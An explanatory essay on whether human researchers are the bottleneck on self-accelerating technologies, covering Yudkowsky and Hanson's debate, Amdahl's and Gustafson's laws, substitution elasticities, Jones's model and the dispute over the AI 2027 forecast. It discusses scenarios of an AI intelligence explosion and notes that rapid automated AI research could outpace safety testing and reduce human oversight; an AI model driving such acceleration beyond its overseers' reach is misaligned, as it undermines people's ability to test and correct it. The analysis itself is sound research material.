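# Human researchers as the limit on technologies that speed up their own development

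## The claim that people set the pace

Some technologies help people build the next version of the same technology. Computers are the usual example. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing chips, and the new chips run that software faster. This is a feedback loop, because the output of the process becomes an input to it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time.

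In principle, a loop like this could keep accelerating. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good predicted that this would happen with thinking machines. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chips, by contrast, improved enormously over several decades but at a fairly steady rate.

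One explanation is that chip design still depended on people. Designers had to learn the trade, work out what to try and agree on it with colleagues, and better computers did not make them much faster at any of this. If so, the limit might lift once AI systems do the researchers' work.

### The argument

1. Some technologies improve the tools with which people develop them.
2. Development also needs human work, and better tools do not replace that work.
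3. The human work did not speed up as the tools did.
4. So each improvement in the tools raised the pace of development by a limited amount, and the loop did not run away.

Yudkowsky (2013) states this claim most clearly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He observed that humanity gained from farming, science and computers but could never use those gains to build bigger brains or faster neurons. He forecast that an AI's growth would climb well above anything in the human record, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind in these ways.

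The claim that human work did not speed up holds only relative to tools, which improved by huge factors while human work improved by much smaller ones. Tim Tyler, arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, accepted that the genetics of the brain had not changed, but replied that culture educates people, machines augment them, and those gains accumulate. That seems right, since a chemist with a search engine finds the relevant paper sooner than one with a card catalogue. The number of researchers has also grown, which adds human work without making any single person faster.

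A bigger problem is the inference that, because loops did not run away, people must have been holding them back. The forum essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives biological evolution as an example of a loop that did not run away. A fitter species has a larger population, which creates more chances for useful mutations, which make it fitter still. That loop involves no researchers, so something else must have restrained it. The essay's explanation is that positive feedback eventually reaches some kind of limit.

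One possible explanation from economics is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which making the technology 1 percent more advanced raises the rate of new discoveries by well under 1 percent if the amount of research labour stays the same. Steady progress in those industries has therefore taken ever more research effort. But the figure would be low either if the remaining ideas were harder to find or if the same number of people could make only limited use of better tools, so it does not show which explanation is right.

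### A workshop with one slow step

Suppose a worker in a small workshop makes saw blades in two steps. Cutting the blank on a power saw takes an hour, and then sharpening the teeth by hand takes another hour. Each blade also tests a tooth design, and the worker fits the best blade so far to the power saw. This creates a feedback loop in which better blades cut faster, faster cutting leaves time for more trials, and more trials turn up better blades.

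Suppose a new blade doubles the cutting speed. A trial now takes 90 minutes where it used to take 120. Another doubling brings it to 75. Even if cutting took no time at all, the hour of sharpening would remain, so the worker could never do more than twice as many trials in a day as at the start. Sharpening is the bottleneck, the step whose slowness holds back the whole, so that speeding up the others gains little. (Amdahl's law is the general formula for this. The slow step also tends to take a growing share of the cost, a pattern economists call cost disease.)

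The power saw and hand sharpening are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful but still needs it. When the saw produces more blanks, a skilled sharpener is worth more to the workshop. A machine that sharpened teeth as well as the worker does would be a substitute, because it could replace hand sharpening. Buying one would raise the workshop's output far more than another improvement to the saw.

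An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 percent. At the start, 1 percent faster cutting gives the workshop about 0.5 percent more trials per day, an elasticity of 0.5. Once cutting takes only 15 of the 75 minutes, the same 1 percent gives about 0.2 percent more, so the loop weakens as cutting gets faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of all its steps, so one small elasticity makes the whole product small.

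The elasticity of substitution is a different number, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. In the workshop, it is zero as long as people sharpen by hand, because unsharpened blanks are useless.

The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate for real research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for computing power and researchers' labour at four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024, and gets opposite results from two defensible models. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, puts the elasticity near zero, meaning that neither input can readily replace the other.

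### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while "accelerating growth" here means that the doubling time shrinks. People often use "exponential" for both, which confuses this subject because a technology can improve a millionfold without its doubling time ever shrinking.

A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay starts with chips whose speed doubles every 18 months while human engineers design them. It then supposes that the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months. After that the engineers think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' worth of thinking in nine months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

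| Doubling | Steady: months it takes | Steady: months since start | Accelerating: months it takes | Accelerating: months since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 18 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 18 | 54 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 18 | 72 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 5th | 18 | 90 | 1.1 | 34.9 |

Chips become 32 times as fast in seven and a half years on the steady route and in just under three years on the accelerating one, where every later doubling would happen before month 36. Nothing physical can keep doing that forever, as Yudkowsky himself said. He also called the scenario unrealistic because the engineers' robotic hands and sensors, as well as their customers and investors, would have to speed up along with their thoughts.

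Growth can also slow down, with each doubling taking longer than the last. A feedback loop is compatible with all of these patterns. In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth factors can encourage one another in a circle without producing acceleration. Yudkowsky granted that many loops stall. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can optimise itself to run faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. He compared this to buying a single bond and spending the interest every year. Compound growth requires reinvesting the interest.

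Saying that past technologies "did not run away" means only that their doubling times did not keep shrinking. People now debate a stronger possibility for AI, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

### Thinking, training and coordination

"Human work" lumps together at least three inputs, and AI could relieve one while leaving another as it was.

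Most versions of the argument start with thinking. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. If researchers were waiting on instruments, the instruments would run around the clock, as they do in astronomy and particle physics, where every minute of instrument time is booked. Doubling the thinking speed of astronomers, he wrote, would just leave them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He concluded that in most fields the researchers' thinking is the slower part. Overnight closing gives some support for this conclusion, but the inference is a little hasty. It shows that an hour of instrument time costs much less than an hour of a researcher's time, but a second team could work at night. If no one hires that team, the laboratory may be short of money as much as fast thinkers.

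Training new human researchers is expensive and takes years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a developer could add artificial researchers much faster by installing more computing power. This comparison covers only the thinking involved in research. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and more computing power helps with that in some fields but hardly at all in others.

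Coordination is the work of dividing a problem among many people and fitting the results back together. The difficulty shows when an organisation adds people to work faster. Some of what looks like a coordination problem arises because certain discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Yudkowsky interpreted the chip maker Intel's behaviour this way. Intel spent around 17 percent of its sales on research and development, so it could have doubled its research staff, though painfully, and it chose not to.

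It is unclear how much coordination has limited research in the past. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods for splitting up research have usually kept pace, and that a lack of research inputs was more often the bottleneck. Coordination could become the main constraint if AI suddenly made researchers abundant and nobody knew how to organise them.

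### Two questions for the evidence

Were people really the limit in the past? And does AI that replaces researchers, as opposed to assisting them, remove that limit?

Human researchers may well have limited progress in chips and many other technologies, but automated researchers could still run short of experiments or computing power soon after they start work. Alternatively, capital, materials or demand may have set the pace all along, in which case replacing the researchers would change less than the argument implies.

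The historical record is long, but the record on AI is short and still growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that people drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history, and that the company now delegates a growing share of the work to its own models. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a similar account that November in its *Technical primer*, which reports that AI agents write and run code, carry out experiments and in some projects propose ideas of their own, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

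Experts disagree about where this leads. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sketch four possibilities:

- **Explosion:** AI automates more and more of the research, and each remaining bottleneck soon gives way.
- **Fizzle:** automation keeps spreading, but the returns to research are too small to compound and progress levels off.
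- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, and people go on doing them at human speed.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, yet it keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution.

In a fizzle, the human role shrinks but progress still doesn't accelerate, which is hard to explain if people alone set the pace. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* addresses this problem by assuming full automation and examining what happens next, separately for the loop that runs through software and the loops that run through chips.

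For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did. This expectation rests on the idea that AI will automate AI research and so set off a positive feedback loop.

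Whether people set the pace affects how much time there is to make advanced AI safe. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power, whereas a lasting bottleneck would spread the same progress over a longer period. AISI warns that a fast enough speed-up could outpace efforts to measure what new systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Toner and colleagues add that people would probably be overseeing less of the research by then.

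## A test of loop strength: change the machines and keep the people

To measure how much engineers benefit from better chips when designing the next ones, one could change their computers, keep the same engineers and see how much the pace of progress changes. Yudkowsky proposed this test in December 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the essay with other posts from the debate over whether a self-improving AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

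### Older and newer computers for Intel

Yudkowsky based the test on his comparison with buying bonds. Giving a man $10,000 would show whether his wealth feeds back into his income. If he spends it, his later income doesn't change, but if he always invests half of any money he gets, his income rises and he can buy more bonds with the extra income.

In the Intel version, Yudkowsky imagined restricting the company's engineers to computers from 1998, then giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not copy the design. He asked how this would affect Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, which he put at every 18 months. He thought it would be very wrong to expect the 2018 machines to cut that to 1.8 months. His guess was "seventeen instead of eighteen months, nineteen instead of eighteen months, something like that." He supposed that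 Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories, and he invited anyone who worked there to correct him.

Ten years of 18-month doublings make computers about 100 times as fast. If that speedup shortens the next doubling from 18 months to 17, progress is only about 6 percent faster. The elasticity is then roughly 0.01, whereas in the saw-blade workshop it started at 0.5.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

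Yudkowsky's second case is the one behind the earlier table of shrinking doubling times, in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The mathematics is short. Call calendar time t and chip speed s. With human engineers, Moore's law is

s = e^t

where one unit of time is about 26 months, the time it takes for speed to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Calendars don't design chips, though. The historical record fits equally well if progress depends on how much time the engineers have spent thinking and experimenting. Call that experienced time y, so that s = e^y. For human engineers y and t are the same, because they experience one year per year, and past data cannot separate the two formulas. They come apart once the engineers run on the chips, because experienced time then passes at the speed of the chips:

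dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(-y) = C - t, where C is a constant set by the starting point. So

y = -ln(C - t)

As t approaches C, C - t shrinks towards zero, so y and chip speed, which equals 1/(C - t), both grow without limit. If the engineers start at human speed, C is one unit, or 26 months. The table's limit came later, at month 36, because its engineers had to complete each doubling before they got faster chips. In the equation, every small improvement speeds the engineers up at once, so the first doubling takes only 13 months.

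Suppose the windfall test is repeated with these engineers, who run on the chips themselves. They get chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge. The chips are 2^6, or 64, times as fast, so the engineers do 64 times as much work per calendar month and progress becomes 64 times as fast. The elasticity is 1, about a hundred times what Yudkowsky's guess implies for human engineers. Faster chips speed up only the tasks that human engineers hand to a computer. Engineers who ran on the chips would do everything faster, and Yudkowsky remarked that they might notice nothing except the planets slowing down in the sky.

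Even these engineers can get stuck. Suppose chips stop improving until someone makes a breakthrough that takes ten years of work. At 64 times human speed, the engineers would do those ten years of work in about eight calendar weeks, but they would get no faster during those weeks, because their speed comes only from better chips. If the breakthrough never comes, they stay at that speed. Yudkowsky told Hanson that such a loop could remain stuck for a billion years.

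### Gains that run out

The self-optimising compiler gains nothing from optimising itself a second time. In an earlier post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky considered a slightly better compiler. It normally runs out of time to look for improvements, so it finds a few more when it runs faster. If the first round makes it 20 percent faster, the second brings the total to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent. The total never passes 25 percent, because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

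He called this ratio k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Gains die away when k is below 1 and compound when it is above 1, even by a small margin. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and Yudkowsky notes that its neutron output doubled every two minutes.

Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's team as an example of an attempt to build such a loop. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could augment human thinking, and he then led a group that made tools to help it make better tools. In 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

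Yudkowsky concluded that the tools did too little to speed up their makers' further progress. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 percent, because the software doesn't help anyone think of a good argument. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent rise in its productivity adds only half a percent to that progress.

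Hanson doubted that office workers with modern computers were only 10 percent more productive than those of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools." Yudkowsky answered that most of the gain in office work was irrelevant, since only gains that go into making better tools can compound. Hanson instead thought Engelbart failed because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Both men's explanations fit, and so does the loss of funding, so I would not put much weight on the case.

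### How much chip designers depend on computers

One reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because engineers have to simulate a chip before they make it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together, and that the cost would still be small compared with its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chips might be harder.

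By 2013, Yudkowsky accepted that engineers needed computer assistance to design a processor with two billion transistors. He could still hold that adding ten years of computing would help them little. If computers and engineers are complements, engineers may be unable to design such a chip without adequate computers and yet gain little from faster ones. But taking ten years of computing away could then do much more harm than adding ten years would do good, so his guess of one month in each direction looks too symmetrical.

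The best-informed reply came from a commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops chip manufacturing methods. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in nearly direct proportion. He said that better simulations let designers cut their safety margins, and that linking old machines together was a poor substitute because software for many processors was hard to write and even harder to change.

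When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He cautiously assumed that manufacturing methods, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip, would improve no faster, since developing them requires a lot of physical experiments.

Jed's reply contradicts Yudkowsky about chip design, but it barely changes his guess about Moore's law if the law means the number of transistors, as it originally did. Jed also explains the small effect differently, with physical experiments as the slow step. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

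A small part of this test has already happened. Around 2004, processors stopped getting much faster at running steps in sequence, yet Yudkowsky reports that transistor density was still on its old trend in 2013. So sequential speed probably didn't limit progress in density. But total computing power kept rising in those years as chips gained more cores, so the episode is only weak evidence about computing power in general.

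### Feedback outside the company

Tim Tyler agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects inside Intel, but he thought Yudkowsky was doing "the wrong sum". Chips also help people elsewhere write software, design monitors and put useful information online, all of which Intel's engineers then use. A fair test would give the newer computers to everyone. In Tyler's view, the steady progress of the past already includes this feedback, so it doesn't show what would happen without a loop.

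Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument a few days earlier, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He granted that knowledge had helped produce more knowledge throughout history, but he distinguished inventing science from rewriting the circuitry that does the thinking, which no human had done. That distinction is a good reason to expect the second kind of loop to behave differently, but it doesn't fix the test, which still measures only what happens inside one company.

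Tyler's point also affects the equation for engineers on chips. Their computers would speed up exactly as much as they did, so computers would never seem to get faster to them, while the chips they had to simulate grew more complicated. Human engineers had the advantage of computers that kept getting faster relative to them. If that advantage was small, as Yudkowsky guessed, it is reasonable to apply the historical curve to engineers on chips. If it was as large as Jed believed, engineers on chips would make less progress per year of their own time than human engineers did.

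### What the model leaves out

Hanson doubted that such loops must accelerate. He also objected that the equation was extremely stark and left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. Yudkowsky had admitted some of this in the essay, noting that cheaper computing would let a company create more researchers as well as faster ones.

The size of the research staff is one of the things missing. Yudkowsky himself reports that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips, so a formula that depends only on elapsed time gives time too much credit. One repair is to make chip speed depend on cumulative research effort, raised to a power r. This r is the returns to research, the percentage gain in the technology from 1 percent more cumulative effort. A fixed group of engineers running on its own chips then behaves in one of three ways:

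| Returns to research | What happens to chip speed |
|---|---|
| r above 1 | Doubling times shrink and speed heads for infinity at a finite date |
| r equal to 1 | Speed grows exponentially |
| r below 1 | Speed keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last |

Yudkowsky adds that Intel's computing power grew faster than its investment. That suggests an r above 1, although spending is a rough measure of research effort. The bottom row of the table counts against another of his claims, that a process folded back on itself should either flatline or blow up. In that row, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last, and this happens across a range of values of r.

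Hanson also questioned how anyone would interpret the result of the Intel test. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether different computers would change progress tremendously or only by a small fraction, but Hanson saw no clear line between the two in a realistic model. An elasticity at least replaces those words with a number. Elasticities around a loop multiply, so if one step has an elasticity of 0.01, the rest of the loop needs a combined elasticity of 100 for the product to reach 1. That seems very unlikely, so if Yudkowsky's guess is right, the loop through Intel's own computers was weak. Jed's estimate for chip design would make that step far stronger.

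### What a small effect would mean

Nobody has run this test. Intel's engineers had newer computers by 2018, but the company's knowledge, staff and factories had changed too, so its history doesn't show the effect of the computers alone.

Suppose someone ran this test and the doubling time fell to 17 months. Faster computers would then have done little by themselves. Two possible reasons are slow human thinking and Jed's physical experiments. Yudkowsky suggested a third in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*: customers may care about the percentage improvement in each new generation of chips, so Intel spends only what it needs to deliver the usual percentage. In that case, demand would determine the rate of improvement, and smarter or faster engineers would mostly save the company money.

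Running the engineers on the chips doesn't settle this either, because everything around them, from their instruments to their investors, has to speed up too. Progress would then accelerate no matter which part had been the slowest. Another commenter doubted that faster design would get very far while chip factories remained so expensive. If sensors and robotic hands were the limit, Yudkowsky's method would be to use their rate of improvement in the equation instead of the chips'. He observed in 2013 that they had tended to improve more slowly than computers. A test of how much human thinking in particular held chips back would have to speed up the thinking and leave the factories and experiments at their old pace.

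## The arithmetic of a step that does not speed up

The saw-blade workshop could at most double its output, and Amdahl's law gives the equivalent limit for any job with a step that doesn't speed up.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a better tool can speed up a share p of it. If the tool makes that part s times as fast, the part takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new:

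S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a tool makes 90 percent of a job 10 times as fast, the whole job becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast tool would make the whole job only 10 times as fast, because the other 10 percent would take as long as before. To get close to that limit and make the whole job 9 times as fast, the tool would have to do its part 81 times as fast. If a tool makes 99 percent of a job 100 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 50 times as fast, half the limit of 100.

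The law takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. His paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40 percent of executed instructions went on managing data, and this work apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but very probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could raise output to five to seven times at most. He made his argument in words, but the formula gives almost the same range. A sequential share of 20 percent limits the gain to 5 times, and a share of 13 percent limits it to about 7.5 times.

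Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. He also admitted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in sequential machines, though nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next. The formula treats the speed of the slow step as fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether that speed will improve.

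### A human step inside a loop

Suppose each generation of a product takes 12 months of machine work followed by 6 months of human work. Each new generation doubles the speed of the machines that help develop the next one.

| Generation | Machine work (months) | Human work (months) | Total (months) | Total if human work also halves (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
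| 3rd | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 6 | 6.75 | 1.1 |
| Eventually | almost 0 | 6 | 6 | almost 0 |

If the whole 18-month cycle halves with each generation, all later generations fit within 36 months of the start, as with Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips. If six of those months are human work that does not speed up, and only the other 12 halve, the developers finish just two generations in that time. Their cycle can never exceed three times its original speed, the same limit Amdahl's law gives when p is two-thirds.

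Machine speed still doubles with every generation, so it ends up doubling every six months, which is fast but steady exponential growth. Someone who saw only the first three generations, which took 18, 12 and 9 months, might well have predicted a runaway, so a few shrinking doubling times are weak evidence that a loop will keep accelerating.

The result also assumes that human work never speeds up, which is too strict. If each generation shortens the human work by 10 percent, the human work in all future generations adds up to 60 months and the machine work to 24, so the endless series fits within 84 months. But 10 percent per generation becomes an enormous improvement per year once generations are short. If human work instead gets 10 percent shorter each year, generations keep getting shorter, but an endless series of them no longer fits within any fixed period. The human limit therefore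 still holds if people improve somewhat, as long as that improvement doesn't accelerate along with the machines.

### Bigger jobs for faster machines

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson, who worked on parallel computing at Sandia National Laboratories, thought this was almost never true in practice. His paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs that simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. These programs spent 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their time on sequential work. Putting those shares into Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 times.

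He explained that scientists with a bigger machine run a bigger simulation, with a finer grid or more time steps, and keep the running time about the same. The sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If the parallel machine spends a share u of its time on sequential work and has N processors, one processor would need u + (1 − u)N times as long to do the same enlarged job. With u at 0.8 percent and 1,024 processors, that is 1,016 times as long.

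Both formulas are correct, but Gustafson had enlarged the job, which made the sequential part a much smaller share of it. On a single processor, the enlarged simulation would spend less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its time on the sequential part, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 1,016.

In the product cycle, developers could respond to faster machines in the same way. If they keep using 12 months of machine time, by the fourth generation they do eight times as much machine work as at the start, but each generation still takes 18 months. To keep up with developers whose cycle has fallen to six months, they would have to make the machines eight times as fast each generation, instead of twice as fast. Whether more simulation can achieve that depends on how well it replaces the human part of the work.

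A speed-up measured on a bigger job can also overstate the gain. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Tom Cunningham (2026) imagines using ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without it. He seems to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so his real gain is much less than a doubling. Gustafson's speed-ups have the same weakness as a measure of scientific progress, because they compare the new machine with a run on one processor that nobody would have waited for.

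### Tasks that can partly replace each other

To allow for this kind of adjustment, economists use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, written ε. Here p is the share of time that people spent on the improved tasks beforehand, and they can freely divide their time again afterwards. Cunningham gives the gain in output, which in the symbols used above is:

S = [(1 − p) + p·s^(ε−1)]^(1/(ε−1))

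When ε is 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, both exponents are −1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When ε is 1, the formula is undefined, but its value approaches s^p as ε approaches 1. The table shows the results when the improved tasks originally took 90 percent of the time.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain with a tool 10 times as fast | Gain with an infinitely fast tool |
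|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6.8 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 7.5 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 9.1 times | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter in practice. So showing that human and machine work are complements isn't enough to show that the ceiling matters. The elasticity makes much less difference for small improvements. In Cunningham's examples, a 10 percent speed-up on half of someone's time adds about 5 percent to output whether the elasticity is 0 or 2. A fivefold speed-up on a tenth of their time adds 8.7 percent when the elasticity is 0 and 40 percent when it is 2. He warns that assuming a constant elasticity is risky for large changes.

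All these figures rely on people moving their time. In the workshop, the same worker cuts and sharpens, so every minute saved on cutting can go into sharpening. If one person only cut and another only sharpened, a faster saw would produce a pile of blanks and no extra blades. When nobody can move time between tasks, the formula becomes

S = [(1 − p) + p·s^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

provided that people had divided their time well to begin with. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are again −1, and the result is Amdahl's law once more.

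The same formula applies whether tasks come in fixed proportions and people move their time freely between them, or tasks can partly replace each other but everyone's hours on each task stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people can move their time, the ceiling is the square of Amdahl's, so it rises from 10 to 100 in the table.

The result also depends on whether the starting point is a measured speed-up or a measured increase in output. In *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assumes that AI has raised researchers' code output about eightfold and calculates that this makes them about 2.8 times as productive overall, largely regardless of the elasticity. With a low elasticity, extra code is worth less, but researchers would also have spent less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of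 coding more than eight times as productive. These two effects nearly cancel.

### Jones's model of AI in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this mathematics to research laboratories. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to progress as fast as possible. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

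Suppose machines become λ times as productive and also take over some human tasks, so that people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they had. Progress per dollar initially speeds up by a factor of

[x·λ^(−b)·(1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − x)]^(−1/b)

where γ is the share of tasks that machines did at the start and x is the share of the budget that went on them. The bottleneck strength b equals 1 minus the elasticity of substitution. If no tasks change hands, ρ is 1 and this is Cunningham's formula again, with shares of money in place of shares of time.

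Jones uses it to measure what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task. For a small improvement, the return equals the machines' share of the research budget. Labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so machines that are 1 percent better would speed up progress by about a third of 1 percent. The return falls as machines improve, because a growing share of the budget goes to people.

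In one of Jones's worked cases, machines already account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive at their tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. Progress becomes (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast. Jones describes Amdahl's law as this same degree of bottleneck, but Amdahl's own formula gives only 1.5, because the laboratory in Jones's model can move money from machines to people. He leaves out this adjustment in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), where he says that infinite productivity at half of all research tasks would only double the speed of progress. If those tasks had taken half the budget, the model in his paper would make progress four times as fast.

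Automating more human tasks has a much larger effect. Progress would be 4 times as fast if infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 percent. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. The case that gave 2.25 gives 7.6 if the elasticity is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Jones bases his value of 0.5 on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. He notes that the study compared teams of different people and did not vary the capabilities of machines. It is uncertain how well the estimate applies to AI. Jones also takes the improvement in AI as given, so his model shows how better AI affects research but leaves out the effect of that research on AI.

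### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, with estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research at successive milestones. The group expected a factor of 5 from a "superhuman coder", 25 from an AI that could do the best human researcher's job, 250 from one vastly better at research, and 2,000 from one much better than people at every cognitive task.

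Software engineer Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speed-ups this large require nearly every detail of research to accelerate. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 0.05 percent of the original work, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, still goes at its original pace.

In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work would go at the old speed, and progress could be at most 100 times as fast. The 1 percent is his assumption. A forum essay, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, points out that published estimates of the human share come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of the minimum human time the work requires.

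The *AI 2027* forecast had already addressed a version of this objection. It described an AI that chose experiments superbly but didn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which took half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup from such an AI to a factor of 2, but progress could more than double if the AI chose much better experiments, because each one would teach researchers more. Newman accepted that better choices could make up for some slow steps but doubted that they could make up for all of them, since AI development also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.

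The most damaging reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed to how *AI 2027* defines its milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so it leaves no research task at human speed. It also works 30 times as fast as people. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought any case against the large speed-ups had to be based on a shortage of computing power.

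Newman answered that speed and numbers help only when AI is competent at the task. A huge team of fast AIs that choose poor experiments may be worth very little. That is a good argument about the period before a milestone, but it doesn't apply to an AI that already meets the definition.

Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could make AI progress faster than expected. In the commenter's example, one task takes people 100 years and 199 others take a year each, with all of them done in parallel. An AI that was 100 times as fast as people at the slow task could finish everything in two years, even if it was only half as fast as people at some of the others. Newman replied that human AI research has no single bottleneck of that kind, and asked the commenter to name one.

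In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He thought the milestones might take longer to reach, because they were broader than he had realised. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, partly because the supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts would grow so little in the meantime.

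## Why slow human work takes a growing share of the cost

Amdahl's law measures a slow step by the time it takes. Employers also pay for that time, and the wages for it rise when workers elsewhere become more productive. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) models an economy in which only some jobs get faster.

### Baumol's two sectors

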